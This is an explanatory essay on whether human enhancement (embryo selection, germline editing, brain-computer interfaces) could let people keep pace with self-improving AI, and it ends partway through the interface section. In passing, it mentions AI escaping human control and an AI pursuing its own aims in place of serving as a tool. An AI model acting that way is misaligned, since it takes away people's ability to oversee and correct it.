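# Human enhancement, self-improving machines and the prospect of a merger

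## What does it mean for humans to keep pace with self-improving machines?

Human enhancement means raising people's cognitive ability above its normal range with drugs, genetics, implants or other technology. For about sixty years, some scientists, science-fiction writers and technology executives have linked it to a worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that machines may come to design better machines and people with ordinary brains would then fall behind. Some expect enhanced humans to keep up. Others expect a merger, which strictly means joining human and machine cognition so closely that they work as one mind or agent. Their proposed routes include selecting or editing the genes of embryos; brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both, without using the muscles or senses; and brain emulation, or running a detailed model of a particular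 brain on a computer so that it thinks as that brain did.

The statistician Irving John Good gave the worry its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human makers could. The new machine could then design a better one again, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes the same idea as a series of generations of machines, each creating more intelligent machines in turn. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, drives the explosion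 because each gain helps to produce the next. The expected result is superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was optimistic about such a machine, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched how it might be built: make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a human baby and then a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the century ended. Both dates passed without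 one, which counts against his timing but not his argument, because the argument doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how long the next would take.

An intelligence explosion does not require the designer to be a machine. A person clever enough to find a better way of making people clever would start the same process. Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", and that the ceiling might last only until those people worked on the problem. He thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed, so improved humans were his fallback. Later writers had a more ambitious purpose for human improvement, which was to keep pace with the machines.

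### Three meanings of "keep pace"

The phrase covers at least three different hopes, and much of the disagreement about enhancement comes from sliding between them.

One hope is that enhanced humans will become superintelligent before any machine does, and then decide which machines to build, if any. This depends only on which happens first, so a slow method of enhancement would be enough if machines progressed even more slowly, and a fast method would fail if it started too late.

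Another hope is that humans and machines keep improving indefinitely at the same rate. This is demanding because growth compounds. If machine ability doubles every *a* years and human ability every *b* years, then after *t* years the ratio of machine to human ability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*). The ratio stays constant only if the doubling times are equal. Any lasting difference between them, however small, eventually produces an arbitrarily large gap in ability.

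The remaining hope is that a combined system of people and machines advances at machine speed while the people keep a real say in what it decides. Their neurons could stay as slow as they are today, as long as their judgement still changes what the system does. If someone always accepts the conclusions their implant delivers, the system they belong to keeps pace, but it would be odd to say that the person does.

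What keeping pace can mean depends on the route. Genes and drugs add no machine part to a person, so a claim that they let humans keep pace has to mean getting there first or matching rates. Claims for brain-computer interfaces nearly always mean keeping a share, since the interface speeds up the connection to the machine and leaves most of the brain as it was. Brain emulation could serve for getting there first or for matching rates, because an emulated person is software and could in principle move to faster computers, though calling such a person "human" stretches the word. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run will probably have to give up their biological core, either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning it. If he is right, only nonbiological successors can match rates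 permanently.

### Who has made the claim, and on what grounds

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated human enhancement as a second route to superhuman intelligence, alongside AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could come about: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI alone because humans come with the hardest development problems already solved. Engineers who build on a working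 mind don't have to work out what a mind is and then construct all of it.

As evidence, he observed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from the user as well as give it. He was more guarded about direct links to the brain. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that one into the optic nerve might carry about a million, but only if surgeons could place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He considered it vastly harder to add a new high-bandwidth channel to the brain's existing ones.

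Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but he had given up that hope by the end of the paper. Amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite, and because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an improved human one. He claimed only that amplification may give people more options. The outline of his 2005 lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, still lists it among the possible paths.

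Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist who founded a cognitive genomics laboratory at the Chinese sequencing company BGI, put most weight on the biological option. His Nautilus essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, begins with the difficulty of AI. Evolution found intelligence by brute force over billions of years, and Hsu thought that people underrate the difficulty of that search because they see its results all around them. Deep neural networks worked, but their theory was primitive and their inner workings might be beyond present human understanding. He could imagine a researcher stumbling on a design that outperforms its inventor, but he found it hard to imagine systematic progress without deeper understanding, which would take better minds. He pointed to Alan Turing and John von Neumann as proof that a few unusual people can start a technological revolution.

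From this he derived a feedback loop in which better minds invent better machine-learning methods, those methods find which genetic variants affect cognitive ability, and embryo selection and gene editing then produce still better minds. Hsu worked on the second step himself, using a machine-learning technique to build predictive models from genomic data. He expected the technique to become suddenly more effective at about a million genomes. He admitted that one would naively expect machines to improve faster than a living species that changes one generation at a time. He answered that genomics was moving quickly, and that ethics would limit experiments on machines once they had memories and a sense of free will. Even so, he described the enhanced human as the driver of change over the next hundred years who is "perhaps eventually surpassed", so he was defending the view that humans could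 improve as fast as machines for a century or so. That view depends heavily on his dates. Hsu took human-level AI around 2050 from a poll of specialists, with superhuman AI less than thirty years later, and he expected the editing of embryos for intelligence to have begun by 2050. A child born that year would be unlikely to do research before 2075. If machines reach human level much sooner than the poll suggested, there will be no enhanced adults yet to help humans keep pace.

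In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) went further and applied Good's recursion directly to living bodies. He granted that changes passed down through generations would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to play out. He put his hope in adults who edit their own genes, test each change in computer simulation first, and use the resulting gain in ability to plan the next edit. In his account, humans are the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion, and narrow but powerful AI supplies their tools. He expected serious self-editing "later this century" but did not estimate how much ability any single edit would add.

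Stephen Hawking is often wrongly said to have wanted people to alter their DNA to stay ahead of computers, as newspapers reported in September 2001. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained his original words and blamed a double translation, from English into German for the magazine *Focus* and back again. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but he called it slow, because the effect of a change takes about 18 years to appear, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw an urgent need for direct connections to the brain, so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. He gave the same answer a month later to the *Daily Telegraph* (Highfield, 2001, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*).

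Hawking's two figures are a strong argument against relying on genes to keep pace. Computer speed that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 4,096 in 18 years. Even if each edited generation were twice as able as its parents, the gap would still grow by a factor of 2,048 in that time. Speed and memory are not intelligence, so the figures show how different the two rates are but don't predict when machines would overtake humans. In the original text, Hawking was asking for humans to keep a share.

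The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had responded to the garbled version within days, in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He agreed with Hawking that machine intelligence was accelerating and, as Angelica reports, called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in conversation. He predicted that the Singularity, his name for the great expansion of intelligence, would come in 2045.

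The later date comes from a calculation of computing power, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second, about Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶. If spending stayed the same, the machines added in one year would then have a billion times the computing power of all living human brains.

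Kurzweil's forecast has barely changed since. Interviewed by Science Friday about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept both dates but said machines would probably pass the Turing test sooner. He still expects people to merge with AI and expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, according to his summary in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, he said they would do this through brain-computer interfaces made of nanobots, molecule-sized robots that enter the brain through its capillaries. People will engineer these interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", according to a sentence from the book quoted in the blogger Christopher Wink's reading notes. On Kurzweil's timetable, machines therefore surpass humans before they help to build the link. He needs humans to keep a share of the expanded intelligence, but the hardware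 count doesn't show that they would. If capacity grows a millionfold and the brain stays its present size, the brain supplies about a millionth of the total.

Elon Musk launched the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016 to get ahead of superhuman intelligence, as Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports. In 2015 he had told the blog Wait But Why that nobody should build superintelligent AI, but in 2017, in interviews for its *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, he said that his warnings had had no effect and that he would therefore try to help develop AI well. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and feared that a small group would monopolise it or that it would escape control. He reasoned that linking AI to the will of many people would lead to results that many people wanted. He rejected genetics for a reason Hawking also gave, that a human takes twenty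 years to grow up. He thought brain interfaces were 8 to 10 years from use by people with no disability, which would mean 2025 to 2027, although he said this depended heavily on regulators and on results in disabled patients.

Musk's aim has stayed the same, but his descriptions of it differ in strength. The Kurzweil Library's *Elon Musk wants to enhance us as superhuman cyborgs* reports that in 2017 he framed the choice as merging with AI or becoming useless or like a house cat. In another interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he spoke of "democratization of intelligence". At a Neuralink presentation covered by Verdict, he said that a high-bandwidth interface would let people "go along for the ride" even if AI turned out benign. Passengers would not have the real share in AI's decisions that people would have if it followed the will of many. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could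 beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports that by August 2024 he was describing Neuralink's long-term goal as closer symbiosis with AI through faster communication.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word most loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merger fell between 2025 and 2075, but said it had already begun. In his account, phones direct what people do, social media feeds shape how they feel, and search engines determine what they think; people then improve the software, and the software helps to design better chips. The merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", chiefly because he expected two rival species to come into conflict. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces,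 so he still seems interested in the literal version. But his evidence that the merger has begun is discouraging for anyone who hopes humans will keep a share of control, because he describes algorithms that steer people, himself included, and that he finds very hard to resist.

### The best case, in four premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, their reasons make a better case than any of them makes alone:

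1. The same technologies serve both sides. Faster computers and better machine learning also speed up genetics, brain science and the design of interfaces, so progress in AI carries human enhancement along with it.
2. Smarter people build better enhancements. Each gain in human ability helps to produce the next, as in Good's loop.
3. Humanity should be judged together with its tools. The proper rival to an advanced AI is the whole of civilisation with its libraries, networks and computers, and a lone unaided brain is the wrong comparison.
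4. Joining the machines removes the contest. Once human and machine form one system, a gain for the machine is a gain for the person too.

The conclusion is that people who take up enhancement, and in the end merge, need not fall behind however fast machines improve.

Vinge, Hsu, Pearce and Kurzweil all hold some form of the premise about shared technologies. Vinge expected results in AI to find applications in intelligence amplification and vice versa, and Kurzweil's nanobots depend entirely on the premise. But it does not establish that humans and machines benefit equally. For example, a method that halves the time needed to find useful gene variants would not make children grow up faster. The premise about smarter people is meant to make up the difference, because it implies that human improvement also compounds. Together, the two premises form an argument that humans and machines would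 improve at the same rate.

The fullest defence of the premise about tools is an essay in The Conversation, written around 2013, when robot football was a fair example of what robots could do. The essay accepts that the individual brain has hardly changed in about 100,000 years and that AI could plausibly overtake it. But people have added to their intelligence since they first used language to store knowledge, through papyrus, the abacus, the printing press and the telephone, which the essay calls "runaway human intelligence". This collective intelligence has no obvious limit, so machines would take much longer to overtake it than to overtake an individual brain. The reasoning resembles the philosophical thesis of the extended mind, according to which a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind. It holds as long as AI is a tool that adds to human intelligence, as the printing press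 did. If an AI pursues its own aims, its abilities no longer count as part of human intelligence but as part of what humans must keep pace with. The essay thinks such a split is unlikely to succeed, because machines would need people to interpret the physical world for them for a long time and nobody has much economic reason to replace what humans do well.

Hawking, Musk and Altman rely above all on the premise about joining with machines. This premise depends least on biology, since it would hold even if genetic enhancement failed completely and the brain itself never improved again. Once the machine's gains count as the person's own, the combined system is guaranteed to keep pace, and the whole argument then depends on how much of that system's thinking and deciding the person still does.

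## How far and how fast could human biology be improved?

Hsu and Pearce's hopes depend on greatly raising the ability of the brain itself, and soon, not just on linking it to a machine. Researchers usually state such gains in IQ points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15, so someone 2 SDs above average scores 130. IQ is an imperfect stand-in for the ability to do original research, but geneticists can measure it in hundreds of thousands of people.

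Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets the most ambitious target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants there to be many people whose intelligence is 7 standard deviations above average, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, because he thinks nobody alive today can solve the problems that advanced AI raises. Current methods fall far short of that target.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

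Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil alter chemical signalling in the brain and mainly keep users alert. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that make nearby neurons fire. Both act quickly and need no new science, but nobody has shown that either makes healthy people much more intelligent.

*SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his view that cognitive drugs are probably not very promising. Its most hopeful figure is a guess by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, not a trial result. He would not have been surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, raised normal people's IQ by 3 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The guide notes that quite a few drugs once looked promising but then attracted little further study. This may be because disappointing results went unpublished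 or because natural compounds get little attention.

Benson-Tilsen is more dismissive. He suspects that magnetic stimulation at most removes an inhibition or a bad mental state, so that people reach their best thinking more often. But people sometimes reach it without stimulation, and he doubts that stimulation would make their best thinking any better.

Changes in how children grow up seem to have raised test scores more than any drug has. According to *SRG 4*, average scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Proposed causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. At that rate a population gains one standard deviation in fifty years, though the trend may be ending. Removing lead mostly restores ability lost to poisoning, so it does little for the people with the highest scores.

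### Why evolution has not already done it

There is an evolutionary reason to expect little from drugs. If a slightly different amount of some brain chemical made people cleverer with no drawback, a mutation would probably have produced that amount long ago, and its carriers would have left more descendants. This principle is called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, any change to the brain that human evolution could have made but did not is neutral or harmful to genetic fitness, which roughly means success in passing on genes. If intelligence helps fitness, a change that raises intelligence must either bring some other disadvantage or be one that evolution could not have made.

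Many possible improvements are ones evolution could not have made. It had no metal, wires or reliable food supply, and it cannot plan a design. Some old disadvantages also no longer matter. A brain that used more energy would have endangered a hunter-gatherer in a lean season, but it would be almost no burden to a well-fed person. People may also accept trade-offs that natural selection would have eliminated, such as greater intelligence but fewer children. Benson-Tilsen adds that recent evolution may even have selected against intelligence above some level.

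Another way around the law is to select against harmful variants more strongly than nature does. New mutations appear in every generation, many of them slightly harmful, and natural selection removes them only as fast as differences in the number of surviving children allow. Everyone therefore carries some harmful variants that natural selection has not yet removed. Replacing them, which *SRG 4* calls "spell-checking" the genome, need not have hidden drawbacks.

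Algernon's law therefore counts most against drugs, because evolution could easily have made the small chemical changes that most drugs make. It counts much less against choosing among variants that healthy people already carry. It becomes a serious worry again for genomes far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived, because nobody knows what side effects they would have.

### Choosing among embryos

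In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. The procedure doesn't alter any DNA, and the couple could have had the same child without it.

The average gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts. Suppose the score explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ among unrelated people, where variance is the square of the SD. Embryos of the same couple differ less than unrelated people do, because they all draw their genes from the same two parents, and the score's variance among them is only half as large. The SD of their predicted IQs is therefore √(*r*²/2) × 15 points. If the best of *n* embryos is expected to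 lie *i* SDs above their average, then

gain = *i* × √(*r*²/2) × 15 IQ points.

For 10 embryos, *i* is 1.54. With a score that explains 12% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × √0.06 × 15, or about 5.7 points. Other values give the following gains.

| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 16.4% | 5.0 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
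| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The bottom two rows are upper bounds. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common variants can explain at least 33% of the variance in current test scores, and one study described in *SRG 4* put their share at about half. Even a genetic score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants would therefore add less than one SD when selecting among 10 embryos. This is consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), which predicted significant but probably not drastic effects from embryo selection alone over the next 50 years.

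Choosing among more embryos brings diminishing gains. *How to Make Superbabies*, a blog post that favors enhancement, puts the gain at about 6 points with 10 embryos, 10.5 with 100 and only 11.5 with 200. It concludes that adding more embryos will never be enough and that the field needs a better technique.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the theory on the genomes of 919 young Greek men. They paired the men at random as if they were couples and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. Their polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, and choosing the highest-scoring of 10 embryos raised predicted IQ by about 3 points. With 5 embryos, the typical yield of one IVF cycle, the gain fell to about 2.5 points.

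Any one family's result could differ widely from the average gain, because most of what shapes a child's IQ lies outside the score. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case, in which the score explains 15% of the variance and the parents' own abilities account for the rest of the genetic contribution. The selected child would have an expected IQ of 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and the child would still have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the population average. Because the researchers could not follow embryos into adulthood, they studied 28 large families with grown children and looked at height, which scores predict much better than IQ. The child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to *Questions and answers on our paper* by the Carmi Lab, the group behind the study.

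### How well do the scores work between siblings?

A score usually predicts differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers, but the formula assumes that it predicts both equally well. Part of its accuracy with strangers does not come from the effects of the genes a child inherits. The score can also reflect ancestry, or genes in the parents that affect the home they provide. A couple's embryos all share these influences, so they don't help the couple choose between embryos.

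The blog essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* quantifies the critics' case. A large study of siblings suggests that common genetic variants can explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ once family differences are removed. In a simulation of 100,000 families using that figure, selecting among 10 embryos raised IQ by about 6 points, which the essay treats as the upper limit for any score based on common variants. The published scores available when the essay appeared explained only 4.9% of the variance. The essay adds that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

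Scores have since come close to that ceiling. In the newest validation, the developers of a commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large research database. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test among unrelated people, and its effect was about 12% weaker between siblings. That lowers the gain from choosing the best of 10 from 6.6 points to 5.8. Outsiders cannot check the 16.4% figure because the developers kept their method secret for commercial reasons. However, a second score that they built from published results was also only slightly weaker between siblings.

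The developers then argued that even this result is too low. The reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck strongly affects the results and obscures part of the score's connection with real ability. Correcting for this noise raises the expected gain from 10 embryos to about 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on a test, but its size depends on how noisy the test is. It accounts for most of the gap between the critic's 6 points and the developers' 7.4, both of which are far below one SD.

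IVF reduces the gain further. The best embryo may not survive freezing, the next may fail to implant, and a pregnancy may end in miscarriage. When Branwen modelled these losses with records from two groups of patients, the 3-point gain predicted from 10 embryos with the best score of 2016 fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Better scores raise these figures but don't prevent the losses.

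Side effects are harder to estimate. Carmi Lab notes that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism. The blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents of a brilliant child would not be dismayed by a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and that selection only picks from existing variation. This is a good answer for gains of a few IQ points, but it is less reassuring about the larger gains that other methods might bring, because those would go beyond natural variation.

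### What companies sell

Commercial screening began with disease. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with polygenic scores in 2021 and that Orchid, which reads the whole genome, followed in 2023. Both companies refused to predict traits such as IQ. In 2025 the startup Nucleus began offering such predictions using Genomic Prediction's data, and a month later Herasight launched, claiming that choosing among five embryos would add 6 IQ points. The noise-corrected figures from the sibling study imply a gain of 5.6 points for the same number of embryos, so the claim is plausible if one accepts the correction and ignores losses during IVF. Herasight accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions.

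Fertility clinics do not offer polygenic embryo screening as standard care, and professional societies warn that it is not ready, according to the 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, from September 2026, found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly in their breast-cancer scores. Its findings do not support using polygenic screening on its own in routine care. No one has yet tested whether children selected as embryos for IQ match their predicted scores, because a proper test would take years or decades.

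Few children could benefit soon. IVF accounts for 2 to 3% of births in the United States, and its price, about $15,000, has barely fallen in twenty-five years. If all of those children gained 5 points, the average IQ of children born that year would rise by between 0.1 and 0.15 points. The effect at the top would be larger. A gain of 5.7 points roughly triples a child's chance of an IQ above 145, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 230 for a child of average parents. That matters more than the average if the purpose is to produce more exceptional scientists, but people with such IQs already exist, and selection would only add to their number.

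### Stronger methods: repeated selection and germline editing

Egg supply is the tightest limit on ordinary embryo selection. In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from cells such as skin cells, would remove that limit. A technician would turn skin cells into stem cells, multiply them and turn them into eggs, so that a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Branwen expected this to yield 1 to 2 SDs in practice. The upper end looks optimistic for IQ alone, because the formula gives only about 1.5 SDs for the best of 500 embryos even if the score explains half the variance. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly calls the technique a priority.

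If scientists could make both eggs and sperm this way, they could also breed embryos with each other. Carl Shulman first proposed this procedure, called *iterated embryo selection*, in 2009. Researchers would pick the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and pick the best again. Each round would bring together good variants from more ancestors, so the gains would add up instead of levelling off. Only the last embryos would need to become children, so a dozen generations of selection might take about a year. Branwen guessed that the method would cost between $1 million and $100 million and thought it was more than ten years off, perhaps decades. The difficult step is still making reliable eggs and sperm from stem cells.

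The gene-editing tool CRISPR can cut a genome at a chosen place and replace the DNA there. Children with edited genomes had been born by 2019, but those edits targeted a single gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and the strongest one found in a 2015 study was associated with only about half an IQ point. Because the other variants are weaker, a gain of 50 points would need far more than a hundred edits, and each additional edit increases the risk of damaging DNA elsewhere in the genome.

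Editing embryos, unlike selecting them, also requires knowing which genetic variants cause a difference in a trait, and for most variants researchers do not know this. A polygenic score often relies on a variant that has no effect itself but sits close to one that does. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to a child together, so choosing an embryo with the harmless marker normally brings the useful variant too. Editing only the marker would achieve nothing. Anomaly told SynBioBeta that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

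Benson-Tilsen thinks strong germline methods, which change the genome a child starts life with, are the ones that will work. He considers editing stem cells, selecting the best individual chromosomes, and selecting repeatedly among cells that go through meiosis, the cell division that shuffles chromosomes and produces eggs and sperm. To estimate the gain, he starts with a genome that scores 10 standard deviations (SDs) above average on a polygenic score. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least √0.12, or about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third, which gives a gain of more than 3.3 SDs, or about 50 IQ points. If scientists learned to trigger meiosis in cells grown in a dish, he thinks repeated selection could produce such a genome in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

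These estimates are his own, and he labels the summary table of his overview as made-up numbers. The calculation assumes that IQ keeps rising linearly with the score out to 10 SDs. Karavani and colleagues mention a very tall professional basketball player whose score for height was just over 4 SDs above average. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear as far out as 10 SDs, and Algernon's law is a reason to suspect that it doesn't. Even if the estimate is right, a child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150, which roughly one person in 2,000 reaches today. Thousands of such children would be an enormous change, but the gain is less than half of the 7 SDs he wants.

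### The unsolved epigenetic step

To grow into a baby, a cell needs the right epigenetic marks as well as the right DNA. These marks are chemical tags on the DNA and its packaging that control which genes are active. They are why a skin cell and a neuron behave differently despite having the same DNA. Eggs and sperm each acquire their own pattern of marks as they form in the body, and an embryo needs both patterns to develop properly. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish while scientists edited it or selected among its descendants will have the wrong marks.

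According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists do not fully know which pattern of marks leads to healthy development, or how to give a cell that pattern once they have chosen its genome. He considers the second problem the main bottleneck for the approach. One possible way round it is to assemble the desired genome from chromosomes taken from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the correct marks. Ordinary embryo selection avoids the problem because it does not interfere with how eggs and sperm form.

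Mistakes at this step could harm a child in ways that appear only years later. A responsible developer would therefore want to see the first children grow up healthy before creating many more, and that wait would lengthen what is already the slowest part of the process.

### The wait for a child to grow up

People enhanced by germline methods would still need 20 to 25 years to grow up and train before they could do original research. An embryo created in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and could start research between about 2047 and 2052. If strong germline methods started to work in 2036, the first people to benefit would begin their research between about 2057 and 2062. Repeated selection in a laboratory shortens the time needed for breeding, but the resulting children would take just as long to grow up.

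The delay also limits the speed of any biological version of Good's loop, in which each enhanced generation finds a way to improve the next. Each round would take at least 20 to 25 years, so at most four or five would fit in a century, even if every generation made its discovery as soon as it started work. Three rounds of 50 points each would still be a very large change, but they would take 60 to 75 years. Each round would also need new variants or new designs, because the best existing variants would run out.

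Benson-Tilsen accepts the delay as a drawback of the method and says that "we probably have time". Whether he is right depends on how quickly AI advances. For enhanced children to help before the middle of the century, they would need to be born almost immediately, and the only method ready for that is ordinary embryo selection, which offers a gain of a few points.

### Changing adults

Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait. Gene editors would enter their neurons and switch many variants to the versions associated with higher IQ. In a newly fertilised egg, an editor has only one cell to change, and every cell of the body inherits the result. In an adult, the editors would have to get into the brain and make the same edits separately in billions of neurons. Benson-Tilsen lists delivery as an obstacle, along with the damage that editors do to DNA.

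He also expects the same edits to do much less in an adult than in an embryo. Many genes that shape the brain do so before adulthood, the periods when children learn most easily have passed, some damage has already built up, and many cells would never receive the edits. He therefore puts the optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 SDs. This is again his own estimate, and no experiment on human intelligence supports it.

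Other proposals for adults are even less certain. One is to find a few master signalling molecules that control large networks of genes, as hormones do, and use them to restore a child's ability to learn. Benson-Tilsen says he has not studied this enough to know whether it makes sense, and the connections that made childhood learning possible may be permanently lost. Another is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplant them into the brain. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but nobody knows how to grow high-quality neurons for this purpose or make them connect usefully with the existing ones.

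Pearce's biointelligence explosion depends on methods like these, because only adults who can edit themselves could go through his loop several times in one lifetime. A ceiling of 2 or 3 SDs would end the loop early. Each round of editing would use up some of the known helpful variants, and to go further, scientists would have to invent new ones and test them in living brains. Adults who gained 2 SDs would still have to spend years learning genetics or neuroscience before they could work on the next improvement.

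## What could a brain-computer interface add to human thinking?

Brain-computer interfaces would avoid the twenty-year wait that slows genetic enhancement, because surgeons can implant them in adults who have finished their training. Engineers can also improve the software without another operation. But an interface leaves most of the brain as it was, so it can improve thinking only if a slow connection to the outside world limits the person, or if the device changes how parts of the brain work together.

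### How an interface reads and writes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can detect. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that directs speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for the sounds of English every 80 milliseconds. A language model then works out the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can speak them in a copy of the voice he had before his illness.

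The decoder picks up an attempt to speak, which is the last step before the muscles move, but not the reasoning that led to the sentence. Part of its accuracy comes from the language model, which uses the predictability of English to correct errors from a noisy signal, much as autocorrect fixes typing on a phone.

A device can also send information into the brain by passing current through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. In the area that handles touch, this produces a sensation that seems to come from the hand. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that works in both directions for one person with complete paralysis of the arms and legs. Stimulation is crude because an electrode can't target particular cells among those around it.

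Brain-computer interfaces differ mainly in how close they get to single neurons and how much tissue they disturb. Electrodes inside the cortex give the sharpest signal, but a surgeon has to open the skull, and the electrodes can shift or cause scarring. Electrodes on the surface of the brain record the combined activity of many cells. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review, describes a surface array that recognised only six spoken commands from a person with ALS but remained very stable, working for three months without recalibration.

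Doctors can implant a brain-computer interface through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. The company Synchron makes a mesh tube that doctors pass through a vein until it lies beside the motor cortex. Its electrodes record through the vessel wall, so they pick up the combined activity of large groups of neurons, and the device can distinguish only a few intentions.

Ultrasound could reach deep into the brain without wires in the tissue, but on its own it tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity by a second or more. Gene therapy might remove this lag by using a harmless virus to give neurons a gene for a protein that ultrasound can detect or act upon. Living-cell interfaces would cover an implant with laboratory-grown neurons, which would grow their own connections into the brain. One implanted cell might reach thousands of others without a wire for each,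 but only if the implanted cells survive and connect usefully. Benson-Tilsen's neuron transplants face the same unsolved problem.

### The best results in people

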